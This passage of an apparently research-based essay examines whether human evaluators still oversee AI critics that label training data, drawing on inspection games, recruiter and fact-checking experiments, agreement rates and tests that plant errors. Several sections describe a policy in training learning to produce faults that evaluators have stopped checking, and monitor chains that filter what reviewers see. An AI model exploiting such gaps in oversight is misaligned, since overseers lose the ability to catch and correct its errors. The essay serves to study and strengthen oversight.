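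But the pair corrects 49 of the critic's 100 errors, while the evaluator who overrides only when sure corrects about 19. A developer who mainly wants accurate labels would choose the confident overrides, which give 91.2% accuracy, but one who fears that the critic's errors are the dangerous ones might accept the pair's 86.8% to correct more of them.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method beats both the AI and a majority vote of three people mainly when the AI is slightly more accurate than a person and their errors are not strongly correlated. If people and the AI make nearly the same decisions, the method never beats both, and a more accurate AI does better alone.

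Some human–AI teams are more accurate than their best member. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, which covers more than 40,000 diagnoses of realistic written cases, groups that combined people's and AI systems' diagnoses were more accurate than either alone because the two made systematically different errors. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering quiz-style questions with AI help were right 81.7% of the time, compared with about three quarters for the best AI on each team and just over a third for the people alone. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both AI responses, so people can add accuracy without often overriding the AI.

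### What hundreds of experiments show together

The results for strong critics are consistent with broader evidence. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g) to compare tasks scored in different ways. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23).

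The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination of the two beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did much worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research team ran the same experiment on different tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

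Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, found much the same among volunteers who judged whether blood was flowing in videos of mouse brains. Novices improved with AI advice but remained less accurate than the AI, while highly skilled volunteers could generally tell when to follow it. The kind of mistake the AI made also mattered. The volunteers were good at recognising flowing vessels, so they could easily reject false reports of blockages. Evaluators may therefore do better with a critic whose false alarms they can recognise than with an equally accurate one that misses flaws they would also miss.

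The 2024 analysis mostly covered older AI systems that gave a prediction rather than an argument. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, and the shortfall shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments.

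In the newer data, human-AI combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The subtask method that Shi and colleagues tested also divided the work, but its raters still corrected fewer of the AI's errors. An average effect can't reveal such a loss, because a team that catches many of the AI's errors and a team that catches none can have the same overall score. The pooled results also don't establish how working with AI affects people's skills over time.

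## Why a reliable critic weakens the reason to check

The running example assumes that the evaluator is right 70% of the time on their own, however good the critic is. This ignores the effort that judging takes. In practice, an evaluator decides how carefully to check each output, and a good critic gives them less reason to check carefully.

### What one check is worth

Checking a verdict improves the label only if the verdict is wrong and the evaluator notices. Let $e$ be the critic's error rate, $d$ the chance that an evaluator who checks will spot an error, $v$ what a correction is worth to the evaluator, and $c$ what the check costs them. A check is worth making when

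$$e \times d \times v > c$$

Suppose a check takes ten minutes, the evaluator spots 70% of errors, and they value a correction as much as 200 minutes of their time.

| Critic's error rate | Average gain from one check | Checking time per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 5% | 7 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| 1% | 1.4 minutes | 23.8 hours |

Checking is worthwhile at an error rate of 10% but not at 5%, and the break-even point is about 7.1%. An evaluator who goes by average error rates would check everything just above that point and nothing just below it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who choose how carefully to verify an AI's work, and its model has similar abrupt jumps. It attributes them to the burden of verification in general, not to any particular formula.

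The table overstates the benefit of checking. Errors that survive in a better critic are probably harder to spot, and if $d$ fell to 35% at the 1% error rate, each catch would take about 48 hours. Evaluators also sometimes change a right verdict to a wrong one. If they do this in 1% of the checks where the verdict was right, then at a 1% error rate, even with $d$ at 70%, checking corrects 0.7% of labels and spoils 0.99%, so the labels become less accurate overall.

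How long a check takes depends on what the critic reported. Confirming a flaw in a named line might take one minute, but searching a program that the critic approved might take thirty. If the gain from checking is worth 1.4 minutes, the evaluator would check the flagged flaws and accept the approvals unchecked, although every flaw the critic missed is among the approvals. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the general problem will get worse because the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it. Slow feedback and scarce experts keep verification expensive, so companies have a reason to deploy unverified work.

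The value $v$ is also the value to the evaluator, which may be much lower than the value to the developer. An evaluator who approves a wrong label may never learn how it affected the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, shallow review is rational even for someone who means to be careful. It cites experiments in which people engaged more when verification took less effort or when errors had visibly worse consequences, and it suggests that telling reviewers to try harder is unlikely to help much.

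Evaluators who care about the result can still choose not to check. Suppose 20 evaluators label data for a model they all use. Each check takes one evaluator ten minutes and gives the group 28 minutes of benefit, shared equally. If everyone makes one check, each evaluator spends ten minutes and gains 28. But an evaluator who skips theirs saves ten minutes and loses only 1.4, their share of the benefit from that check. Each evaluator therefore does best by skipping, whatever the others do, even though all 20 would rather that everyone checked.

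### Formal and real authority

An evaluator who stops checking still has the final say. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a subordinate proposes projects to a principal, who can overrule anyone. If she knows the options, she picks the one she likes best. If she doesn't, she approves whatever the subordinate proposes because she might otherwise pick something worse, and the subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

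How much the principal finds out is her own choice. Let her favourite project be worth $B$ to her and the subordinate's favourite $\alpha B$, where $\alpha$ measures how well their interests match. The subordinate knows the options with probability $q$. If she stays ignorant, she can expect $\alpha q B$, so knowing the options herself is worth an extra $(1-\alpha q)B$. She investigates until

$$(1-\alpha q)B = g'(E)$$

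where $E$ is her chance of finding out and $g'(E)$ is the cost of raising it a little further. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.8, the left side is $0.6B$. If both are 0.95, it is just under $0.1B$. A principal with a capable, well-meaning subordinate therefore investigates little, and she is being sensible.

Overload has the same effect, because it makes finding out harder. So does lack of time. Aghion and Tirole mention outside members of a thesis jury, who first engage with a thesis once it is finished, when they can do little except accept it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* relays a report that a system at Stripe, a payments company, produces more than 1,300 software changes a week, which people still review. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take over 200 hours a week. The paper notes that the number of changes doesn't show whether human review altered any verdict.

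In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who is too busy to check a subordinate's projects loses some control but may still gain, because a subordinate who expects less interference works harder to find good projects. A critic probably offers no equivalent benefit. Its effort on a verdict doesn't depend on whether it expects to be overruled, unless its training has taught it to respond to that. An evaluator who rubber-stamps a critic's verdicts therefore gives up control and gains only the time saved.

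### When a worse AI is worth choosing

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to a company that employs a person and an AI. The AI finds the company's best option with probability $E$ and needs no effort to do so. The person has to work to find out about the options. If the AI has the final say, the person's findings matter only when the AI has found nothing, which happens in a share $1-E$ of cases. If the person has the final say, their findings always count, but the AI is a fallback that gives them a share $\beta$ of what their own favourite option would. Their effort satisfies

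$$g'(\text{effort}) = (1-E)\,b \quad\text{or}\quad g'(\text{effort}) = (1-\beta E)\,b$$

where $b$ is the value of the person's favourite option to them. The first equation applies when the AI decides and the second when the person does. The person never works less when they have the final say, since $\beta$ is at most 1. But in both cases they work less as the AI improves.

The company can lose from this. In the simplest version of the model, suppose the person's favourite option is worth 80% as much to the company as the company's own favourite, and the AI has the final say.

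| AI finds the best option | Person finds out about the options | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 37.5% | 62.5% | 0.69 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.91 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

An AI that finds the best option less than three quarters of the time is worse than no AI, because the person's effort falls by more than the AI makes up for. If the person has the final say, the threshold rises to 80%. Athey and colleagues also show that the company always prefers a better AI if the person's interests differ enough from its own, or if the person's effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality. The company would always adopt a perfect AI.

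When the critic is right 90% of the time, the company is better off than with any less accurate critic (last column), but the person knows about the options in only one case in ten (middle column). This measure of value leaves out any need the company has for someone who could tell when the AI has gone wrong.

Athey and colleagues describe two ways to keep people putting in effort. A company can choose an AI less reliable than the best available, or it can let the person decide and use an AI biased against that person's interests, so that they work to keep its recommendation from being adopted. Both are poor ways to run a critic, because any extra errors that evaluators miss end up in the labels. Planting known errors, which the developer can remove before training, gives evaluators a similar reason to check without making the critic worse.

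### When the inspected party adapts

In the inequality, the critic's error rate is the same whether or not anyone checks, but a policy in training produces more of whatever faults go uncaught. Game theorists study such situations as inspection games, in which an inspector decides whether to check and the inspected party decides whether to break the rules.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works through ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If every passenger paid, checks would waste money, and if nobody checked, nobody would pay. The only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, therefore has some checking and some dodging. With a fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1 per check, inspectors check 5% of passengers (the fare divided by the fine), which makes dodging cost as much on average as paying. About 1.7% of passengers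 dodge (the cost of a check divided by the fine), which brings in just enough fines to cover the checks. So the share of dodgers depends on what makes checking worthwhile for the inspector.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the same reasoning to a model that solves problems and an auditor that decides whether to check its answers. They need not assume that the model thinks about rewards, only that training makes rewarded behaviour more common. In equilibrium, the share of bad answers is

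$$\frac{\text{cost of an audit} + \text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{reward for a catch} + \text{cost of a false alarm}}$$

If the auditor loses 1 point for each audit and another for each false alarm, and gains 9 for a catch, a fifth of the answers are bad at equilibrium. Raising the reward for a catch to 39 brings this down to 5%. Doubling the penalty on the solver doesn't change the share, because the auditor can then check half as often before bad answers become worthwhile for the solver again. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues point out that training won't necessarily settle at this equilibrium, so they adjusted the rewards as training went on. With a small language model as solver, this cut false answers on programming tasks by up to 52%. Their auditor was also an AI, so the experiment doesn't show how human evaluators would respond to larger rewards.

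Adaptation changes which outputs are worth checking. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 programs, of which the critic misjudges 10%, and 1,000 summaries, of which it misjudges 1%. Evaluators have time for 200 checks and spot 70% of the errors in the outputs they check. If they check only programs, they catch 14 errors. If they split the checks evenly and choose outputs at random within each group, they catch about eight. So when error rates are fixed, evaluators catch more errors by checking where the critic has been less accurate in the past.

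Suppose a fault earns the policy one point more than honest work if nobody catches it, and loses 20 points if somebody does. Once evaluators check more than 7.1% of outputs, faults earn less on average than honest work. If evaluators split their checks evenly, they check 10% of the programs and 10% of the summaries, so training rewards faults in neither. If they allocate checks by past accuracy, they check 20% of the programs and none of the summaries. Training then rewards faulty summaries, and the good record that led evaluators to skip the summaries goes out of date.

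The checks must also be hard to predict. Munich's inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, and Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised them in time. Random checks can still be more frequent in some places than others. Avenhaus notes that inspectors should check more where there is more to gain from cheating, which for a policy means checking more for the faults that raise its score most.

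Once checks have made faults rare, checking is no longer worthwhile by the inequality, so an evaluator who decides case by case will stop. *Inspection games* (2002), by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, discusses the value of leadership, in which the inspector commits to an announced strategy. A developer could make such a commitment by setting aside a fixed share of outputs, chosen at random, for checking, and paying for the time even if the last hundred checks found nothing.

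### Recruiters with better and worse AI

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software job. They had to judge applicants on mathematical ability alone, which Dell'Acqua knew from the applicants' scores in an international skills survey. He gave some recruiters no AI and others an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or almost 100% of the time, and told them which they had. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. The results cover the last 32 applications, after a practice round, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

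| AI's accuracy | Time per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with a better AI (85% accurate) made less effort and did worse than those with a poorer one (75% accurate). They clearly spent less time on each application, but the one-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). Only a score that also counted the recruiters' confidence showed a nearly significant difference (p = 0.05 to 0.06). Recruiters with the 85% AI also did not work noticeably less than those with no AI. The group with the 75% AI was the unusual one, spending 50% longer on each application. The number of details that recruiters clicked to uncover hardly differed between groups.

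Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes a more basic objection. Recruiters with the 85% AI were right 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed it. Even those with the almost perfect AI lost about 14 points by departing from it. Collins also notices that the instructions varied in more than the accuracy figure. They described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the other as performing "well" and making "some", so it isn't clear what the recruiters reacted to.

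Dell'Acqua's theory assumes that a person who makes an effort always finds the right answer. If so, a person should work whenever the AI leaves enough doubt to justify the effort, and distrusting the AI never does harm. But the recruiters were right only 72.3% of the time without help, and it may be impossible to judge someone's mathematical ability from a short CV, however carefully it is studied. When effort is this unlikely to reveal the AI's mistakes, $d$ is small, and working harder mostly produces more wrong overrides.

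### Fact-checkers and a confident AI

A larger experiment measured both the lost effort and its consequences. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky had about 3,500 online workers judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Workers saw GPT-4o's calibrated probability that each statement was true and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance at $20.

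Workers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it put the odds at 50:50. On average, showing them the AI's probability cut their effort by 9% to 11% compared with hiding it. But Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated that the accuracy of the workers' own research, leaving out the AI's probability, fell by only about 0.1 points overall, and by 2.7 points on the statements that the AI thought were probably false.

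The larger loss came from giving the AI too little weight. When the AI rated a statement less than 33% or more than 69% likely to be true, workers would have done better to follow it. They were overconfident in what they had found themselves, and 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI. Radiologists in the earlier study by Agarwal, Moehring and others showed the opposite pattern, and the researchers suggest that professionals may know their own limits but distrust outside advice.

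The researchers then tested several ways of dividing the work.

| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its help | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

The best design had the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high and people decide the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's probability on those uncertain cases added almost nothing.

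A better AI shrinks even this role. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, and calculated the results, assuming people would respond to a given probability as before. Working alone with web access, Sol was right 86.4% of the time. The best design would send people 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and would beat full automation by 0.4 percentage points instead of 2.3. If people decided every case after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Sol is probably more accurate than these figures suggest, because the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of 20 supposed errors the researchers examined.

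### Why the two experiments differ

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky contrast the modest drop in effort among their fact-checkers with the drop of nearly 40% in Dell'Acqua's study. That 40% compares recruiters who had the better AI with recruiters who had the worse one. Recruiters with the better AI spent only about 7% less time than those with no AI, a difference that was not statistically significant and is close to the drop among fact-checkers. The main difference left to explain is therefore why the 75% accurate AI made recruiters slow down. The instructions described that AI less favourably, which may be part of the reason.

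The recruiters and the fact-checkers also had different information. Dell'Acqua's recruiters got a recommendation on each candidate but only one accuracy figure for the AI as a whole, so they had to decide how hard to work from its overall accuracy. The fact-checkers saw a separate probability for each statement, which gave them a different $e$ in the inequality for every case and let them save their effort for the doubtful ones. This probably explains why their reduced effort did so little damage, and it is a reason to show evaluators a critic's confidence if that confidence is well calibrated.

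Neither experiment shows what happens after people work for months with a critic that is wrong once in a hundred cases. The nearest evidence comes from the recruiters who had the almost perfect AI. They barely sped up and overrode it about 15% of the time, but they worked for only an hour, for a new client who might hire them again. Evaluators who have gone weeks without finding an error have had much more time to learn that checking isn't worth the effort.

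The design that automates confident cases is the best one for a fixed set of facts from Wikipedia. With Sol, it would leave 861 of every 1,000 statements to the AI, with no human check. A policy trained on those labels could learn to produce the mistakes that the AI confidently approves. Having people check a random 5% of the confident cases would add about 43 human checks per 1,000 statements. On the experiment's figures, those checks would not improve the labels, so an evaluator given the choice would skip them. They are worth doing only because a policy in training adapts to the labels.

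## How to tell whether oversight still exists

Checking a random share of confident cases would not have improved the labels in the fact-checking experiment, but a developer who trains a policy on those labels still has good reason to run the checks. This is hard to reconcile with the third premise of the argument for deference, that the purpose of oversight is accurate labels.

Suppose two evaluators work with the same critic for a year and always record its verdict. The first reads each output and forms a view, then defers to the critic because it is right more often than the evaluator is. The second never opens the outputs. Their labels are identical and therefore equally accurate. Then a faulty update makes the critic approve programs that don't run. The first evaluator would notice within days, while the second would go on recording approvals.

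Always following the critic eventually makes the labels less accurate. Suppose the critic breaks once in two years, its accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, and the fault lasts six months unless an evaluator reports it. An evaluator who always follows the critic produces labels that are 80% accurate over the two years. A second evaluator checks the critic's work and sometimes overrides it by mistake, which lowers accuracy by two points in a normal month. But this evaluator reports the fault after one month, the developer repairs the critic, and the labels are 86.4% accurate over the two years.

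Oversight of a critic is a person's standing ability to notice that a verdict is wrong and stop it from taking effect. An evaluator can produce excellent labels without that ability. A defender of the premise could fairly reply that the example supports it, since the reason to notice a broken critic is to get the labels right. But this changes the premise to one about accuracy over the whole life of the system, including the months when the critic fails. The labels recorded so far can't show what an evaluator would do in those months.

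### What an overseer needs

If the critic wrongly reports a security bug in line 14, the evaluator needs several things to stop the mistake. They need evidence that would look different if the verdict were false, such as the code itself and not just the critic's summary of it. They also need enough knowledge of databases to judge that evidence, the power to change the outcome, and the disposition to use that power when the critic is wrong, even at the end of a long shift.

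An evaluator can lose the power to correct training labels without knowing it. In the running example, the critic is right in 79.4% of its disagreements with the evaluator. A developer might therefore treat the evaluator's overrides as probable mistakes and drop those outputs from the training data. The evaluator could still press an "override" button, but this would never put a corrected label into training.

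The evaluator stops an error only if all four conditions hold for it. Suppose the evaluator sees the evidence for 90% of the critic's errors and could recognise 70% of those. They act on half of these, and the developer keeps 95% of the resulting labels. The evaluator then stops only 30% of the critic's errors. Showing them all the evidence would raise this to 33%, while getting them to act on 90% of the errors they could recognise would raise it to 54%.

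*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar list, by Sterz and others. It requires an overseer to have causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it), self-control (which a tired or drunk overseer lacks) and fitting intentions (the motivation to do the job properly). When the overseer works with a critic, it helps to separate evidence from the ability to judge it, because a developer can supply missing evidence by changing what is on the screen, but fixing a lack of ability takes training or a different evaluator.

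*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is present but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to do the job, and so has only formal authority.

### Control that seldom steps in

An overseer can be in control while rarely intervening. The philosopher Philip Pettit describes a kind of control he calls virtual, or standby, control. Someone driving home from work may follow the usual route out of habit, but their judgment still controls the journey if it would take over when habit led them wrong, for instance at a closed road. Similarly, an evaluator who adopts nearly all of a critic's verdicts can still be in control, provided they would step in when a verdict was wrong.

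The ideal evaluator in the running example has standby control over some of the critic's errors. They correct 192 of its 1,000 errors. On another 508 they lean towards the right answer but defer anyway, so they have no standby control over those. An evaluator may therefore control how a critic handles obvious database bugs but not how it handles timing leaks.

When a critic is right 97% of the time, even the ideal evaluator never overrides it. The evaluator can still control whether to keep following the critic, if they would notice its accuracy falling and stop. They need information about the critic's record to do that, and reading one more output won't provide it.

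If an evaluator's willingness to override the critic has never been tested, it may not exist. Drivers following GPS directions sometimes meet a closed road, so they have some evidence that they will use their own judgment when the directions are wrong. But an evaluator who has not overridden the critic for a year has the same record as one who never would. Asking evaluators doesn't help much, because most people would say that they would speak up.

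The ability can also fade with disuse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight "degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over, and they cite studies that link long use of automated systems to lost skills and reduced vigilance. The evidence on recent AI agents is thinner, and some of it is people's own accounts of losing touch with code they were supposed to review. Still, because an evaluator's ability may have faded, last year's test is poor evidence of what they can do now.

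### What the agreement rate leaves out

Developers can easily measure how often an evaluator's final judgment matches the critic's verdict, and a rate close to 100% looks like rubber-stamping. Here are three evaluators working with the critic from the running example.

| Evaluator | Agreement rate | Accuracy | Critic's errors corrected | Critic's right verdicts overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only when sure | 97.4% | 91.2% | 19.2% | 0.8% |
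| Overrides the same share of outputs at random | 97.4% | 87.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Always adopts the critic's verdict | 100% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The first two evaluators have the same agreement rate, although one makes the best possible use of what they know and the other chooses when to override the critic no better than at random. If the critic is right 90% of the time, an evaluator who agrees with it 97.4% of the time could have any accuracy from 87.4%, if every override is a mistake, to 92.6%, if every override is right.

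Accuracy doesn't show whether oversight exists either. An evaluator who always adopts the verdict is more accurate than one who overrides at random, but neither is overseeing anything. Together, the last two columns are more useful, because an evaluator who responds to the evidence overturns wrong verdicts more often than right ones. The first evaluator overturns 19.2% of wrong verdicts and 0.8% of right ones.

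Demanding more overrides would be a mistake. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. This comparison can reveal too many overrides. If an evaluator overrides 15% of verdicts and the critic is wrong on 10%, at least a third of the overrides are mistakes. The comparison is much less reliable for detecting too few, because the ideal evaluator overrides only about a quarter as often as the critic errs and would look negligent, though nobody with the same knowledge could do better.

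### Checking that makes people surer of wrong answers

Time spent checking does not prove that oversight exists either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who judged answers from a model they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". An evaluator with a good critic is in much the same position.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation involving Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated how likely each answer was, read the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, and then researched online for about twenty minutes before giving a final probability. Half also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

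GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants given its suggested research questions were right on 73% and those without them on 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. After several weeks of work, neither group had done better than they would have by copying GPT-4's answers. Experts later judged that, for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

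Participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. One participant wrote that they had found nothing that specifically disputed the AI's answer, so they could only conclude that it was correct.

That reasoning isn't always bad. Finding no contradiction is evidence for an answer, and it is stronger evidence when the search was more likely to expose a wrong one. Suppose GPT-4 is right 75% of the time. If twenty minutes of research exposes half of its wrong answers, finding nothing should raise confidence to about 86%. If it exposes only one in ten, confidence should rise to about 77%. So even a perfect reasoner becomes more confident in the wrong answers that research fails to expose. But its average confidence across all the wrong answers would fall, because research would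 expose some of them, whereas the participants' average confidence rose. There were only twelve wrong answers, so a few unusually misleading questions may account for part of the effect.

In an earlier experiment, 192 people chatted freely with a model before answering questions. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. That half was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other half and 75% for the model alone. Reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage.

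These results were less encouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues, who found in 2022 that people chatting with a model could beat both the model and unaided people on hard questions. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed that study's transcripts. On the test of factual knowledge, people did best when they didn't consult the model, and each further message they sent went with 7% lower odds of a right answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. But people probably also send more messages about questions they find hard, which could also explain the pattern. The pattern didn't appear in the study's other test, on long stories that participants had no time to read, where they would seldom have known the answer in advance.

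A person who answers the questions they know and defers to a model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without examining anything the model wrote. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-choice questions, and a model is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. The person scores 47.5% alone by guessing the rest, and 79% by deferring to the model instead. If the model is right 95% of the time, the gain over the model alone falls from 9 points to 1.5. In both cases, the person would catch the model's errors only on the 30% of questions they can answer.

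### Comparing people with simple deference

Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any method of overseeing AI with what people would achieve by deferring to the AI. Many experiments instead use an easier baseline called consultancy, in which a model argues for an answer that the experimenter assigns, and the assigned answer is wrong half the time. Anyone who always believes this consultant scores 50%, so a new method that reaches 70% looks twenty points better. But if the same model would have argued for the right answer 75% of the time when left to choose, people using the new method did five points worse than they would have by copying the model.

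In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend, so a judge who always believes it is as accurate as the model. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model.

A person who beats the deference baseline has added accuracy, but may have done so by answering the easy questions. People can also fall short of the baseline and still catch many errors, as happened in the running example when a second evaluator settled disagreements. To find out whether anyone could stop the critic when it is wrong, a developer has to look at the cases where it is wrong. Overall scores don't show accuracy on those cases separately. In the study by Shi and colleagues, accuracy on the AI's errors fell, but this was not visible in the overall scores.

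### Tests that can fail an overseer

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, treats human oversight as one more verification stage whose reliability has to be established. The overseers' own impressions are a poor guide to that reliability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that a new interface for reviewing an agent's work made people faster and more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

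One better test is to record the evaluator's judgment before they see the critique. Ghanem points out that someone who reads the machine's verdict first no longer makes mistakes independently of it. In the running example, the evaluator's first judgments match the critic's verdicts on 66% of outputs. If the critic became no better than a coin toss, that rate would fall to 50%, and the drop would be clear within about 200 outputs. If the evaluator always defers, their final labels would still match the critic's verdicts 100% of the time.

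A smaller decline is harder to detect. If the critic's accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, the rate at which evaluators' first judgments match its verdicts would fall only to 62%, and it would take about a thousand outputs to be fairly sure of the change. The developer would also have to work out whether the critic or the evaluator had got worse. The check also requires evaluators to make their first judgments carefully, which they may not do if they know that the critic's verdict comes next.

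Another test is to plant errors. The developer takes outputs with known answers, shows the evaluator false verdicts on some of them, and counts how many of those verdicts the evaluator overrides. *Known Good, Known Bad* describes a related procedure for checking AI judgment in science. In its 2026 protocol, someone first establishes the right answer independently, then introduces one known error. The protocol also compares a neutral condition with one that explicitly calls for an audit.

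The same comparison can show whether evaluators are unable to catch errors or just don't tend to look for them. Suppose an evaluator catches 14 of 20 planted errors when asked to look for them and 3 of 20 during ordinary work. The evaluator has the evidence and can judge it but seldom does so unprompted, so a course on security bugs wouldn't address the problem. If they caught 3 of 20 both times, the course might help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes testing ability more directly, by questioning the people in charge about the systems they oversee. The proposal includes measures to counter cramming and the use of AI to help with the answers.

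Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio, which he designed for AI systems that build and test software, can measure the difference. It divides the rate at which a verifier misses a system's own flaws by the rate at which it misses independently planted ones. If an evaluator misses 60% of the critic's real errors and 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the planted test greatly overstates how well the evaluator catches real errors. Frequent planting can also make evaluators more alert. That may improve their work, but the score then applies only while the planting continues.

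Someone also has to audit the cases where evaluator and critic agree, because most of the surviving errors are there. The ideal evaluator's label matches the critic's verdict on 9,736 of 10,000 outputs, and 808 of those labels are wrong. A developer who investigated only the 264 overrides would find 192 mistakes by the critic and 72 by the evaluator, but none of the 808 errors they share. An expert who checked 300 randomly chosen agreements would find about 25 of the shared errors.

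The number of cases needed depends on how often the critic errs, because only the cases where it errs can show whether the evaluator corrects it. About 30 errors are enough for a rough answer. The ideal evaluator would correct at least three of 30 about 94% of the time, and one who overrides at random would do so about 4% of the time. An evaluator who corrects six of 30 might still have a true correction rate anywhere between 8% and 39%. Finding 30 real errors takes about 300 cases if the critic is wrong 10% of the time and about 3,000 if it is wrong 1% of the time. At ten minutes a case, experts would need 50 hours for the first critic and 500 for the second. Planting errors saves most of this work, because the developer already knows where they are.

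Testing only the human reviewers can miss failures earlier in the chain of review, because at large AI companies other AI systems often decide what those reviewers see. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes planting flaws to test the whole chain, and says that nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers. Suppose an automated monitor flags 80% of planted flaws, a filter passes one in ten of the flagged cases to a person, and that person recognises 90% of the flaws they see. People then catch 7.2% of the planted flaws, although a test of the reviewer alone would give a score of 90%.

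### What the law counts as human involvement

Lawmakers have had to make a similar distinction for decisions about people, such as those on loans and job applications. Their rules seldom apply to evaluators who grade training data, but they show how hard it is to define real human involvement.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that involving a person in a decision can take it outside the rule, and that outsiders may then learn little about what that person does.

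The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about a lender that refused a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. A company therefore can't escape the rule just by having someone else sign the refusal. But how strongly a lender draws on a score is close to an agreement rate. It shows whose judgment usually determines the outcome, but not whether the lender would spot a wrong score.

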